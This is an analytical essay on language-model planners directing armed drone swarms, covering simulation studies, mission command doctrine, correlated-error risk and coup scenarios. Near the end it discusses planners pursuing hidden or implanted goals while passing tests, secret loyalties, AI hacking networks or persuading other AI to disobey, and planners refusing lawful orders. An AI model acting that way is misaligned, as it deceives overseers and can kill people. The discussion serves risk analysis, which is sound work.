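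Each query took one to two seconds, and the interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 seconds. Conventional solvers did about as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann see the advantage in not having to set weights for distance, speed and priority, since weights that work in one scenario may fail in another. But the model still has to trade distance off against priority, and it does this internally, so no one can inspect the weighting it uses.

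The test was also fairly easy. The researchers supplied the threat levels and priorities, so the model didn't have to infer them from plain language. The targets didn't manoeuvre. In the published algorithm, a conventional solver makes the first assignment, and the model is prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. A model that copied its input back might have scored well. The paper's sample reply includes an explanation that two interceptors were reassigned, but the assignment is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt. The sample may be only an illustration, but a supervisor who read only the explanations would miss such a mismatch.

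Ullah and colleagues varied how much control a language model had over task values. In one of their teams, each defender scored the available tasks with a formula and bid for the best one. With little authority, the model could only choose among preset weightings, rank the intruders and name a few preferred tasks. With more authority, it set the weights itself and multiplied the value of pursuing each intruder by a number from 0 to 2. A multiplier of zero made the defender ignore that intruder.

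Giving the extra authority to a cheap model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, increased the share of episodes with a successful intrusion by 38 percentage points. A stronger model with the same authority let intruders through about as often as the cheap one had with little authority. The danger therefore depends on the model, but the case for handing over the values is weak if it takes a much better model just to get the same result as before.

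### How well planners and executors work together

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* contains some of the most direct evidence on language models that run drones. Iannoli and colleagues gave six models three plain-language missions for ten simulated drones: cover an area with cameras, fly a star formation without collisions, and collect sensor readings to decide whether to irrigate a field. They ran each mission ten times per model.

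Results varied widely between models and between missions. With a planning tool that calculated positions, GLM 4.7 covered the area in every run, Grok 4.1 Fast in 70% and GPT-5.2 in 20%. GPT-5.2 often reached the right positions but then failed to land the drones and switch them off. It scored 100% without the tool, but only because that test was much more lenient. A single drone had to take off and land inside the area, with no collisions. Grok failed even this version in every run. In the formation test, the best model succeeded in 60% of runs.

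The irrigation test is the closest to a decision about attacking. Its simple rule was to irrigate if average humidity was at or below 57% or the temperature was at least 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek tended not to when it should have. A commander who replaced GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek would have kept the same error rate, but the typical error would have changed from acting wrongly to failing to act. All six models are old by December 2026, and newer ones would probably do better, so the failure rates are a poor guide to a planner bought today.

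Poor results can also come from the executor. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested this in simulated computer networks under attack. Every five steps, a planner chose which part of the network to defend. At each step, an executor chose whether to place a decoy there, disconnect a computer or do nothing. The paper first used policies trained for that network in both roles, then replaced the planner with a language model, then replaced both. The table shows the share of steps on which the attacker gained a new foothold or achieved its final aim. The language model in these results is Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters.

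| Planner and executor | Foothold, 15 computers | Final aim, 15 computers | Foothold, 1,010 computers | Final aim, 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, trained policy | 5.32% | 1.22% | 17.95% | 15.20% |
| Language model, trained policy | 7.15% | 16.45% | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Language model, language model | 1.15% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 0.00% |

Pairing the language-model planner with the trained executor made results much worse on the small network and somewhat better on the large one. Results improved greatly only when the language model also chose the individual actions. On the large network, planners with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters had identical scores when paired with the trained executor. A plausible explanation is that the executor made so little use of its instructions that better ones made no difference.

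This counts against a design that puts all the capability in the planner, but the analogy with drones is loose. An executor that defends a network has to choose among many computers, while a drone that must watch 400 metres of road has few choices to make. Doppalapudi and colleagues also used a single random seed and left out the fourth combination, a trained planner with a language-model executor, so their results can't separate the effect of a better executor from that of a well-matched pair. Using a language model in both roles isn't always better, either. With the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, the attacker gained a foothold on 17% of steps in the large network.

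A capable planner directing simple executors has worked in a video game. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose among four trained skills, such as fighting or retreating, for each of two players in a contest to hold a zone. The language model's team won 67% of its matches and lost 19% against a team whose players each used one policy trained for the whole game. Against a team with hand-written rules, it won 46% and lost 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The single-policy team killed about two opponents for each player it lost, by far the best ratio of the three teams, but still lost most of its matches. If a military judged its planner by kills, the planner could likewise score well and fail its mission.

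### Central, layered and distributed planning

In a centralised system, one planner assigns every task. In a layered system, the planner sets tasks for groups or chooses behaviours, and lower levels fill in the details. In a self-organising swarm, the weapons share the planning.

Language models are slow, so designers usually layer them above faster controls. In the video game, the model chose skills about twice a second, and those skills acted 12.5 times a second. Ullah and colleagues' models took a median of two seconds to answer, while conventional controllers adjusted each defender's movement every tenth of a second. The researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their answers, so the results don't include the effect of the delay. A central solver is much faster, but someone still has to supply the values it uses.

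Central planning puts the heaviest load on communications. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) notes that every machine must upload its observations to the centre, so the load grows quickly with the size of the team. In war, each transmission also helps the enemy locate the sender. Mammadov and colleagues therefore designed an auction that needs few rounds of messages. Each platform calculates how much each of its weapons would lower the total in the assignment formula, and shares those figures as bids. The platforms accept the best bids and discard any that conflict with them. On problems with up to five targets, the auction came close to the best possible plan within one or two rounds. But each platform waits for all the others' bids before proceeding, so a lost link could hold up the whole group.

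In principle, a central planner with complete information and enough time can always find the best plan. Its advantage over other designs shrinks when information is late or missing. Ullah and colleagues compared a central language-model commander with a team that bid in an auction and a team whose members each chose alone. In each 40-second episode, four defenders faced two or four intruders. Intruders got through in 32% of episodes against the commander's team, 29% against the defenders who chose alone and 15% against the auction team. Limited radio range raised the commander's rate by 18 percentage points, while no network problem changed the auction team's rate by more than five points.

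That result is clearer evidence for auctions than for distributed planning. The auction team had a scoring formula and a conventional algorithm to settle conflicts, while the commander was a cheap language model that assigned tasks directly. With a stronger model as commander, intruders got through 12 percentage points less often on a perfect network. No team had a central planner with a conventional solver, which would have been the natural comparison for the auction.

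Other comparisons are mixed. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination* found central planning more efficient for two vehicles, though the gap was smaller on harder tasks. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots that each planned for themselves and held periodic discussions did better on long tasks than a central planner. The central planner had to work from a compressed summary of the situation and sometimes gave two robots the same job. At the bridge, a central planner directing small swarms would probably work best, because each swarm could keep dividing up its work after losing the link to the planner.

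Even when the platforms share the planning, they don't choose how much each target is worth. In Mammadov and colleagues' auction, the platforms need not reveal the total number of platforms or their full stock of weapons, but they all work from one shared list of targets and their values. A commander, a staff or a language model has to write that list before the bidding starts.

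## What does mission command ask of a subordinate, and can a machine provide it?

Armies developed rules for delegating decisions to subordinates long before they could delegate to computers. The best-known approach, mission command, began in Prussia after its army lost badly to Napoleon at Jena in 1806. Reformers spent decades debating how to command large armies over wide battlefields. They came to see that an officer in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would respond better if he could act on what he saw.

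Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, turned this into a method. He thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so commanders should issue only the most essential orders, naming the main objective and each unit's mission, and leave the tactics to subordinates. He also warned that a commander who keeps intervening does other people's jobs and ends up with more tasks than he can finish. The German army put these ideas into its regulations in 1888. The approach is called *Auftragstaktik* in German, roughly "mission tactics".

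The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a manual usually called ADP 6-0, adopts the approach for much the same reasons. Plans have to change once fighting starts. There are too many important decisions for one person to make, and no one person knows enough to make them all. Communications also fail, and subordinates who know the purpose of an operation can then carry on without new orders.

One of the manual's examples is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, which was meant to protect troops landing by sea. Winds of up to 40 knots blew the 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever German or Italian positions they came across, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. But if a hundred armed drones lost contact with their planner, few commanders would want them to attack everything nearby that looked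 military.

### The seven principles

ADP 6-0 bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares other armies' lists and finds that they overlap only partly. The British and NATO lists both include trust and understanding. The British list adds commander's intent, unity of command and freedom of action, while NATO's adds unity of effort, timely decisions and decentralised execution. Neither names initiative or risk acceptance as a separate principle. Only the Australian list includes verification, which may be the most useful addition if the subordinate is a machine.

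Armies often fall short of this doctrine. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the army's training and doctrine command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) praised the new manual but criticized it for not confronting an increasingly detailed style of command. A planner should therefore be compared with the subordinates armies actually have, some of whom get very little freedom.

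New technology can lead commanders to delegate less or more. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) studies US forces from 1989 to 1993 and treats new technologies as both inhibitors and facilitators of mission command. A general who can watch a single truck on drone video may be tempted to give orders about it. But according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, the army's more recent guidance, Army Doctrine Note 1-26, is about replacing large headquarters, which are now easy to find and hit, with a scattered network of small ones. A commander who has to keep moving and limit her radio signals needs subordinates who can work without her direction.

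### The principles at the bridge

**Competence.** Army commanders judge how far to trust subordinates partly by watching them train. This works because an officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a map. AI abilities are less even. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) cites test results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols concludes that armies should qualify AI agents task by task. The list of tasks is short for a drone that watches a road, but nobody can write a complete list for a planner that must interpret any order a commander might give.

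The manual defines **mutual trust** as shared confidence that people can rely on one another and do their jobs. Trust has to run in both directions because subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to back them. A machine planner doesn't need that encouragement, but the commander must still be able to trust it. The planner must also trust the drones, in the limited sense that it needs an accurate estimate of how often their reports are wrong.

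**Shared understanding.** In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent one within days and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. This reply showed Grant that Sherman understood how his part served the whole campaign. A planner can send the same kind of reply, and the commander at the bridge would be wise to ask for one at 05:31. It would show her how the planner had interpreted her order, but not that the planner would act accordingly. Drone 37 has no such understanding to share because its task order leaves out the reason for the task.

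Under Army doctrine, a commander's intent should be short enough to remember, and soldiers should understand the intent of commanders two levels above them. Suppose the division above the brigade plans to send its own tanks across the bridge at noon. A planner given only the brigade commander's intent, to keep enemy vehicles off the bridge, might destroy a truck in the middle of it, which would also block the division's tanks. To avoid this, the planner could read the division's whole order in seconds, but it would then have to work out which parts matter at the bridge.

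**Mission orders** state the result without specifying the method. The commander's sentence at 05:30 is a fair example. Drone 37's order does the opposite by specifying its 400 metres of road, finishing time and battery reserve.

The manual makes **disciplined initiative** a duty. Subordinates must follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act on their own judgment within the commander's intent. They must consider whether acting would further that intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of upsetting the wider operation. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from their orders. By contrast, a simple drone that loses its link should finish the task it already has or fly home.

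**Risk acceptance.** The manual has commanders weigh risk to the force and the mission against the likely benefit. Software is good at such calculations once it has the numbers. But when the force consists of cheap drones, the risk to it is small and no longer gives much reason for caution. Most of the remaining danger at the bridge is to people on the road and in the school.

### Intent for the planner, detailed orders for the drones

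The design therefore applies mission command only to the planner, which receives intent and is free to interpret it. The drones receive detailed orders of the kind Moltke told commanders to avoid, but his reasons apply less to them. He objected to detailed control partly because one man could not keep up with it, whereas a solver that assigns 10,000 weapons in three minutes can. He also relied on the officer on the spot knowing more than headquarters. Here, a drone detects the truck first, but the planner has reports from all the drones and is better able to interpret them.

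Moltke's remaining reason, that orders may arrive too late or not at all, still holds. A drone cut off from the planner has only its last task order, so the planner has to think of any exceptions to that order in advance.

The manual also lists factors that should determine how tightly a commander controls a subordinate, including training, trust, shared understanding, the level of risk, and legal and ethical ambiguity. By these criteria, a newly installed planner ought to have less freedom than an experienced officer. It may know more doctrine, but it has no record with the commander, and its orders can kill people in ambiguous circumstances. Advocates of the design usually argue that the planner should have more freedom than the officer because it is faster.

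### The case for command over control

Hepworth and colleagues make the best case for applying mission command to machines. They argue against "meaningful human control", a popular standard in debates on autonomous weapons, which they take to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. Common versions of the standard require a trained operator with enough time and information to step in, a thoroughly tested system, and clear accountability.

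They object that this standard defeats the purpose of autonomy, because an army would buy a machine that can act alone and then forbid it to do so. Constant supervision also slows decisions when speed matters and needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. Finally, armies assign responsibility through command, so a colonel answers for what her captains do even though she doesn't control their movements.

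Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a human sets the purpose and limits and the machine acts within them. They explicitly allow the machine to break its mission into parts and delegate those to other machines, as the planner at the bridge does. They also think a robot that can do only a few things in narrow conditions would be little use to a commander, because it couldn't interpret intent. Their model therefore suits the planner much better than the drones.

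Lacey (2026) goes much further in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicting that AI will run at least the decisive early battles of future wars and that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on AI that matches people at every cognitive task. If he is right, the commander's intent will be nearly all that a human contributes to such a battle, so the wording of a sentence like the one at 05:30 will matter a great deal.

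Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their model with a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send a helicopter. The commander orders the vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take him to surgery. It offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. She picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report if it becomes too easy to detect, and notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time.

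The vehicle slows down on a dusty track, which adds 2 to 3%, and reports this to her. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The best detour adds 7%, and the vehicle's message about it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

This example shows disciplined initiative clearly, but it's an easy case. The vehicle exceeds a numerical limit by two percentage points to pursue an aim that everyone shares. Going ahead was the cautious choice because waiting for permission would have endangered the patient, whereas when an armed drone has no link, waiting usually keeps someone alive a little longer.

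Hepworth and colleagues then rate how far each principle applies to uncrewed systems and compare their ratings with those R. J. Bunker gave in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army. They leave out competence, which Bunker thought machines could have.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, if it means confidence that the machine works |
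| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The four upgrades are a reasonable forecast, given how much AI has improved since 2020. They are weak as findings because they rest partly on the story, whose writers simply decided that the vehicle would understand its orders. The rating for shared understanding is the hardest to accept, since Hepworth and colleagues note that researchers measure only the human's understanding of the machine. Nobody has yet defined the machine's side of shared understanding.

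### What trust between people rests on

Both sets of ratings give "no" for mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way trust may be enough, provided the machine is reliable and people oversee it. A sceptic would answer that reliability is only part of why a commander trusts a captain.

Mission command also depends on trust, which, according to the U.S. Army manual, grows slowly out of common training, hardship and a common professional language. An AI planner can learn the language, and a commander can run hundreds of exercises with the planner. But she may not keep the same planner for long if the Pentagon replaces models as quickly as its January 2026 strategy requires.

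Liability also matters, because a captain who misuses her authority can lose her job or go to prison, and she knows this when she decides. Nichols, who favours commanding AI agents as subordinates, accepts that they are not answerable in this way and concludes that commanders must take responsibility for every risk. If punishment is useful only for its effect on behaviour, developers could arguably use training instead in situations they foresaw. In a situation nobody foresaw, the captain still has a reason to be careful, because she expects to have to explain herself afterwards.

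Human subordinates can also refuse orders. A captain who refuses to shell a school protects the people in it and saves her commander from a terrible mistake. Software that obeys every order provides no such check, but if it can refuse, it might do so in the middle of a lawful operation, for reasons that reflect the choices of the company that trained it. Military buyers are likely to dislike that risk, even though a planner that never refuses is a worse subordinate by the standards armies apply to people.

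Given these objections, a commander has fewer reasons to expect good decisions from a planner and would need evidence from tests to replace the missing reasons. The objections do not show that a planner would make worse decisions.

### Refugees at the bridge

Supporters can answer that a planner needs a working model of the commander's intent that is good enough to act on, not a conscience or a career. Hepworth and colleagues make this argument about understanding. They say the machine lacks a person's grasp of the mission but can represent its aims and limits. The bridge example is a good test of this argument.

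At 09:40 about 300 people leave the town on the west bank and walk east towards the bridge, with two army trucks among them. The commander's radio link is down. Her order was to keep military vehicles off the bridge, which taken literally means the planner should attack the trucks. But the order's stated purpose was to stop the enemy reinforcing the town, and these trucks are leaving it. A planner with a working model of her intent would let them go. In this case such a model is enough, and the planner might do better than a tired lieutenant.

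Now suppose the column is walking west, into the town, and the trucks may be carrying soldiers. The purpose of the order now favours an attack. The order doesn't mention refugees, because nobody expected any. A current language model would probably recognise the danger to them without being told. The harder problem is deciding how much weight to give the refugees against the soldiers who might reach the town. The commander never set that weight, and the outcome can depend on it. In the school example, a penalty large enough to move a drone elsewhere had to be much larger to call off the attack.

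Army doctrine tells a subordinate who is in doubt and out of contact to act if she can do so within the commander's intent. For a planner with armed drones, the opposite default seems safer, which is to keep watching and not attack in circumstances the order didn't cover. The drawback is that some reinforcements would get through, and an enemy who learned of the rule would deliberately drive his trucks among refugees.

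In a third version the people are heading east again, because the enemy garrison left during the night. There is no garrison left to reinforce, so the commander would want the bridge open. Her order no longer serves its purpose, and disciplined initiative is largely the ability to notice when that happens. A lieutenant at the bridge could ask the refugees why they were leaving, while the planner's drones can only count them and measure how fast they walk. Unless the planner sends a drone over the town, it could follow the intent until noon and close the bridge needlessly.

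### The institutions behind a good subordinate

The lieutenant thinks to ask partly because an army spent years training her. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that automation also depends on the institutions around it. The argument starts from economics. AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in any missing information, such as whether a shape is a truck. This makes good data more valuable, along with judgment about which outcomes are worth having. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

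Businesses get data and judgment from stable institutions, such as shared standards, enforceable contracts and agreed goals. War tends to destroy those conditions. Enemies deceive each other and change their methods, every campaign is new in some ways, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects automation to succeed where armies have already made a task routine, as in logistics and administration, and to struggle where they haven't.

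Air defence against drones, the job the US Army chose Lattice for, is well suited to automation because the goal is clear and a test range can supply much of the data. So is watching a stretch of road. Interpreting a commander's purpose is not, because mission command exists for situations that routine doesn't cover. If Lindsay is right, the planner is the hardest part of the design to automate, even though the design depends on it most.

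Some of his argument is out of date. He treated judgment as something only humans could supply, and he doubted that machine learning could handle long chains of reasoning that need common sense. Language models now reason at length and will rank outcomes on request. But an army still needs an agreed standard for judging whether a model's ranking is right.

Lindsay also repeats a warning from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for American missile defence. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable because people kept repairing it in the field. The military flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He thought a missile war would be over too quickly for such repairs. A six-hour operation at a bridge also leaves little time for repairs, though in a long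 war there is plenty of time between operations.

People have to do that work, and they need experience to do it well. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgment through practice and that relying on AI erodes it. If an army wanted its planner to treat refugees the way a good officer does, it would need records of what officers had done in such cases, and enough experienced officers to agree on which decisions had been right.

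## Where does the risk concentrate: in the planner, the links or the weapons?

A planner that misjudges refugees harms nobody in a classroom exercise, but the same software could kill many people if it controlled armed drones. The risk therefore depends on the planner's authority, meaning what it can set in motion without anyone else's agreement, as well as its capability, meaning what it can work out.

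*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Paul Scharre, 2016) compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, assuming they all use the same sensor and targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one target. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles, and only one of them needs a person's approval before each shot.

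Suppose the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM would hit a friendly radar only if it came across one in its few minutes of flight, while the Harpy would have hours to find one. The drone that attacks without human approval could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. All four weapons have the same capability and differ only in how much time, space and ammunition people have given them to use it. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before a person corrects it.

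### Is the danger in the mind or in the weapons?

Some people on internet forums about AI risk think the weapons hardly matter. They argue that if an AI can devise and carry out a plan to use a warship for its own ends, the danger began when somebody built that AI. Even without being given weapons, it could use a civilian robot to pick up a gun, break into a military network from a rented server, or persuade another AI to disobey its orders. They therefore think that keeping such an AI away from weapons would only slow it down a little.

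This is plausible for an AI that is far better than people at breaking into networks. Obstacles would slow a weaker AI, and each one would give somebody a chance to notice it. An unarmed AI would have to get into the command network and forge an order before it could attack anyone at the bridge, whereas the planner only has to send a task order. The argument also holds only if somebody has already connected weapons to a network. Even a very capable AI can't hijack a drone that accepts no remote orders, so limiting what software can command also protects against AI systems the army doesn't own.

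Other people on the same forums think the danger lies in how much power a program is given, since even a stupid program is dangerous if someone connects it to nuclear warheads. Two accidents with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, whose software is nothing like a mind, support this view. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft also failed, and the operator approved the shot, which killed the crew. Nine days later, another battery detected a missile that didn't exist. Its operator switched it to "ready", either unaware or forgetting that it would then fire automatically, and it shot down a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. According to Scharre, these were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign.

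But a crude system tends to fail in ways that people can learn to expect. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so the army had plenty of warning, though it didn't fix the problem in time. Militaries would buy a planner because it can reach its goal in ways nobody has listed. A more capable system would probably make fewer mistakes like the Tornado shootdown, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to predict. Authority therefore sets how much harm a system can do before somebody stops it, while capability affects how likely the harm is and whether anyone can foresee it.

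People can also keep a faulty system from doing harm by giving it no authority to act. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which could only raise an alarm, reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

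### Joining capability to authority

A third group worries mainly about the combination. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, in which powerful AI controls the drones locally and an even more powerful AI coordinates them worldwide (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). DroneXL (2026) takes his point to be that capable AI would remove the accountability that many separate people now provide. In his swarm, unlike the one at the bridge, the drones are powerful too.

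*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning that brings particular risks, such as misidentifying targets or escalating unpredictably, and that machine learning must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only as advice. The original Harpy fails the first condition because its tracking software was simple. The planner at the bridge meets both, and so does a drone whose neural network recognises trucks, if its reports inform decisions to attack. The test therefore classes the whole system as risky and doesn't single out the planner.

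Simmons-Edler and colleagues would also ban "AI generals", AI systems that command human soldiers. They argue that such systems make things up and that people trust them too readily. Their ban wouldn't cover a planner that commands only machines, although a simple drone is even less likely than a soldier to question a bad order.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise argues that the urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into more military settings, rather than autonomy itself, which is old. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, written before language-model planners existed, rated the risk from commonly voiced fears as low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that includes many other steps. That is a good reason to worry less about a single drone, but the planner takes over much of that process. If it picks the targets, checks the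 no-strike list and writes the report afterwards, few people remain to catch its mistakes.

The combination best explains the danger at the bridge, but it does not show how much worse one planner is than a hundred separate decision-makers.

### One error or a hundred

If 100 drones each have a 2% chance of an error on a mission, such as attacking the wrong vehicle, and the errors are independent, there will be two errors per mission on average. Ten or more errors would happen in only about one mission in 29,000.

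Now suppose the drones work perfectly, but on 2% of missions the planner misreads its order and misdirects all 100 drones. The average is still two errors per mission, but 49 missions out of 50 have none and the other has 100.

The variance, which measures how widely the number of errors spreads around its average, captures the difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

X is the number of errors, n is the number of drones and p is each drone's chance of an error. The correlation between any two drones' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the drones always err together. The part before the bracket is the variance for independent drones, and the bracket accounts for errors that coincide. Each drone can err alongside 99 others, so the formula multiplies r by 99, and even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the variance.

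Simple drones often don't fail independently, because they run the same software, and this weakens the argument against the planner. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all failed when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, because people differ.

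Suppose the drones' recognition software works poorly in low sun, which occurs on one mission in 50. Each drone has a 50% chance of an error on those missions and about a 1% chance on the others. The average is still two errors, but the correlation is now 0.24. The table compares the three cases by standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Case | Average errors | Correlation | Standard deviation | Missions with ten or more errors |
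|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones err independently | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Drones share a flaw in low sun | 2 | 0.24 | 7.0 | 1 in 50, with about 50 errors |
| Planner misdirects perfect drones | 2 | 1 | 14.0 | 1 in 50, with 100 errors |

Simple weapons with identical software can therefore produce a disaster without any planner. The army could reduce that risk by buying drones from several makers, so that low sun wouldn't make them all fail, but a mixed fleet wouldn't protect against a planner that sent every drone to the wrong place.

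The example overstates the planner's risk in two ways. It assumes that every planner error reaches every drone, but only some do. If the planner misunderstands the purpose of the operation, all its task orders may be wrong, but if it gets one battery level wrong, it loses one drone. The example also assumes that the planner has the same error rate as a drone. A planner that misread one order in 500 would cause 0.2 errors per mission on average, a tenth of the figure for the independent drones. An army that cared only about the total number of wrongful attacks should prefer that planner. But a hundred wrongful attacks in one morning could start or widen a war, while the same number spread over a year might not.

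Errors with a common cause can also be easier to stop. If the drones attack ten seconds apart and the commander needs a minute to notice the problem and halt them, she stops them after about six wrong attacks, and the average falls from 2 errors per mission to 0.12. A halt button is much less useful against independent errors, because one drone's mistake is no reason to ground the other 99. But to notice the problem she needs a source of information other than the planner, and the button is useless if all the drones strike within ten seconds.

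### Five ways to fail

**A badly stated aim** can cause a failure before the software does anything. The commander at the bridge told the planner to keep "military vehicles" off it, meaning enemy ones. If two of her own engineers' trucks arrive at 08:50, a planner that follows the order literally will attack them. Scharre compares this literalness to that of an alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m. Ordinary tests of the planner wouldn't reveal the fault, because the planner would be doing what she asked. She might catch it by having the planner explain its plan, or by buying a planner that asks clarifying questions.

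**A misread aim** occurs when the planner misinterprets a clear order. Every task order that depends on the misread part is then wrong too. This is most likely in unfamiliar conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how AI systems can perform much worse outside their training data, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. Repeated tuning for one place can make this worse, so a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in Europe may do badly in the tropics. The drones' recognition software has the same weakness. If all the drones report a tractor as a tank, the planner has little evidence of the error.

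A planner may also understand the order but **pursue a different goal**. Its training may have given it a goal that its developers didn't intend, or somebody may have built one in on purpose. This is harder to detect than a misreading, since such a planner could explain the order correctly and behave well in tests until it had an opportunity to act. A simple drone is poorly suited to carrying out a hidden plan because it knows so little about the operation. Someone could hide a trigger in its recognition software, but the trigger would have to be something the drone's camera could see. The next section covers experiments on how often language models act against their instructions when they have real authority.

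An enemy can attack any part of the system, and the damage depends on which part. Fooling one drone's camera misdirects only that drone, but a disguise that fools the software all the drones share works on the whole fleet, like the low sun. Scharre cites a study in which neural networks identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. False reports can give the planner a wrong picture of the entire road.

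The links are a risk mainly because the drones obey orders that arrive over them. An enemy who can forge those orders can make the drones do anything the planner could, without a capable AI of his own. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack his own side will probably suspect a trick, but a simple drone can make only the checks its designers built in. Jamming stops orders from arriving, and its effect depends on what the drones do when they lose contact.

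Finally, **a commander can misuse the system**. Even if she states her aim clearly, the planner understands and obeys, and the links are secure, the result can be a massacre or a coup. The usual remedy for a planner that misreads orders or pursues its own goals is to make it follow its commander more faithfully, which makes this failure worse.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most developed argument about misuse. It argues that anyone who plans a coup today must persuade soldiers to take part. In established democracies soldiers rarely do, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that could fully replace soldiers would remove that need. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army either, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep the rest of the army from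 intervening.

The bridge example shows how much a single planner could change this. If a commander orders the pilots of 100 remotely controlled drones to attack a peaceful protest, and each pilot has a 5% chance of refusing whatever the others do, the chance that at least one refuses is above 99%. Real pilots influence one another, so the true figure could be lower. A lone refuser couldn't stop the other 99 pilots, but he would be a witness and might encourage others to refuse. A single planner would refuse for all the drones or for none. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", and Business Today (2026) reported his warning that a single leader could control an army of 10 million drones.

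Forethought describes several routes to such a coup. A head of state could insist that military AI put his orders first, which would be easy to justify if he is lawfully the commander-in-chief. Somebody at the AI developer could give the system a secret loyalty to one person. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A third route is to hack many systems at once through a flaw they share. In a force organised like the one at the bridge, the planner would be the obvious target for all three. A group with exclusive access to very advanced AI might also build its own weapons in secret, without involving the army's planners.

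One reply is that today's drones couldn't hold a capital city, because their batteries run down quickly and people have to charge, arm and launch them. Forethought accepts this and writes about AI much stronger than the systems of early 2025, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does. Until such systems exist, ground crews keep some of the soldiers' power to refuse orders. But a crew that loads a drone in the morning may not know what the planner will order the drone to do that afternoon.

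Armed forces care a lot about the chain of command, so they have good reason to test for hidden loyalties and flawed command arrangements. Forethought expects them to be careful but thinks a crisis or a strong rival could rush them. The Pentagon's plan to field new commercial models within 30 days of release lends some support to the concern about rushing.

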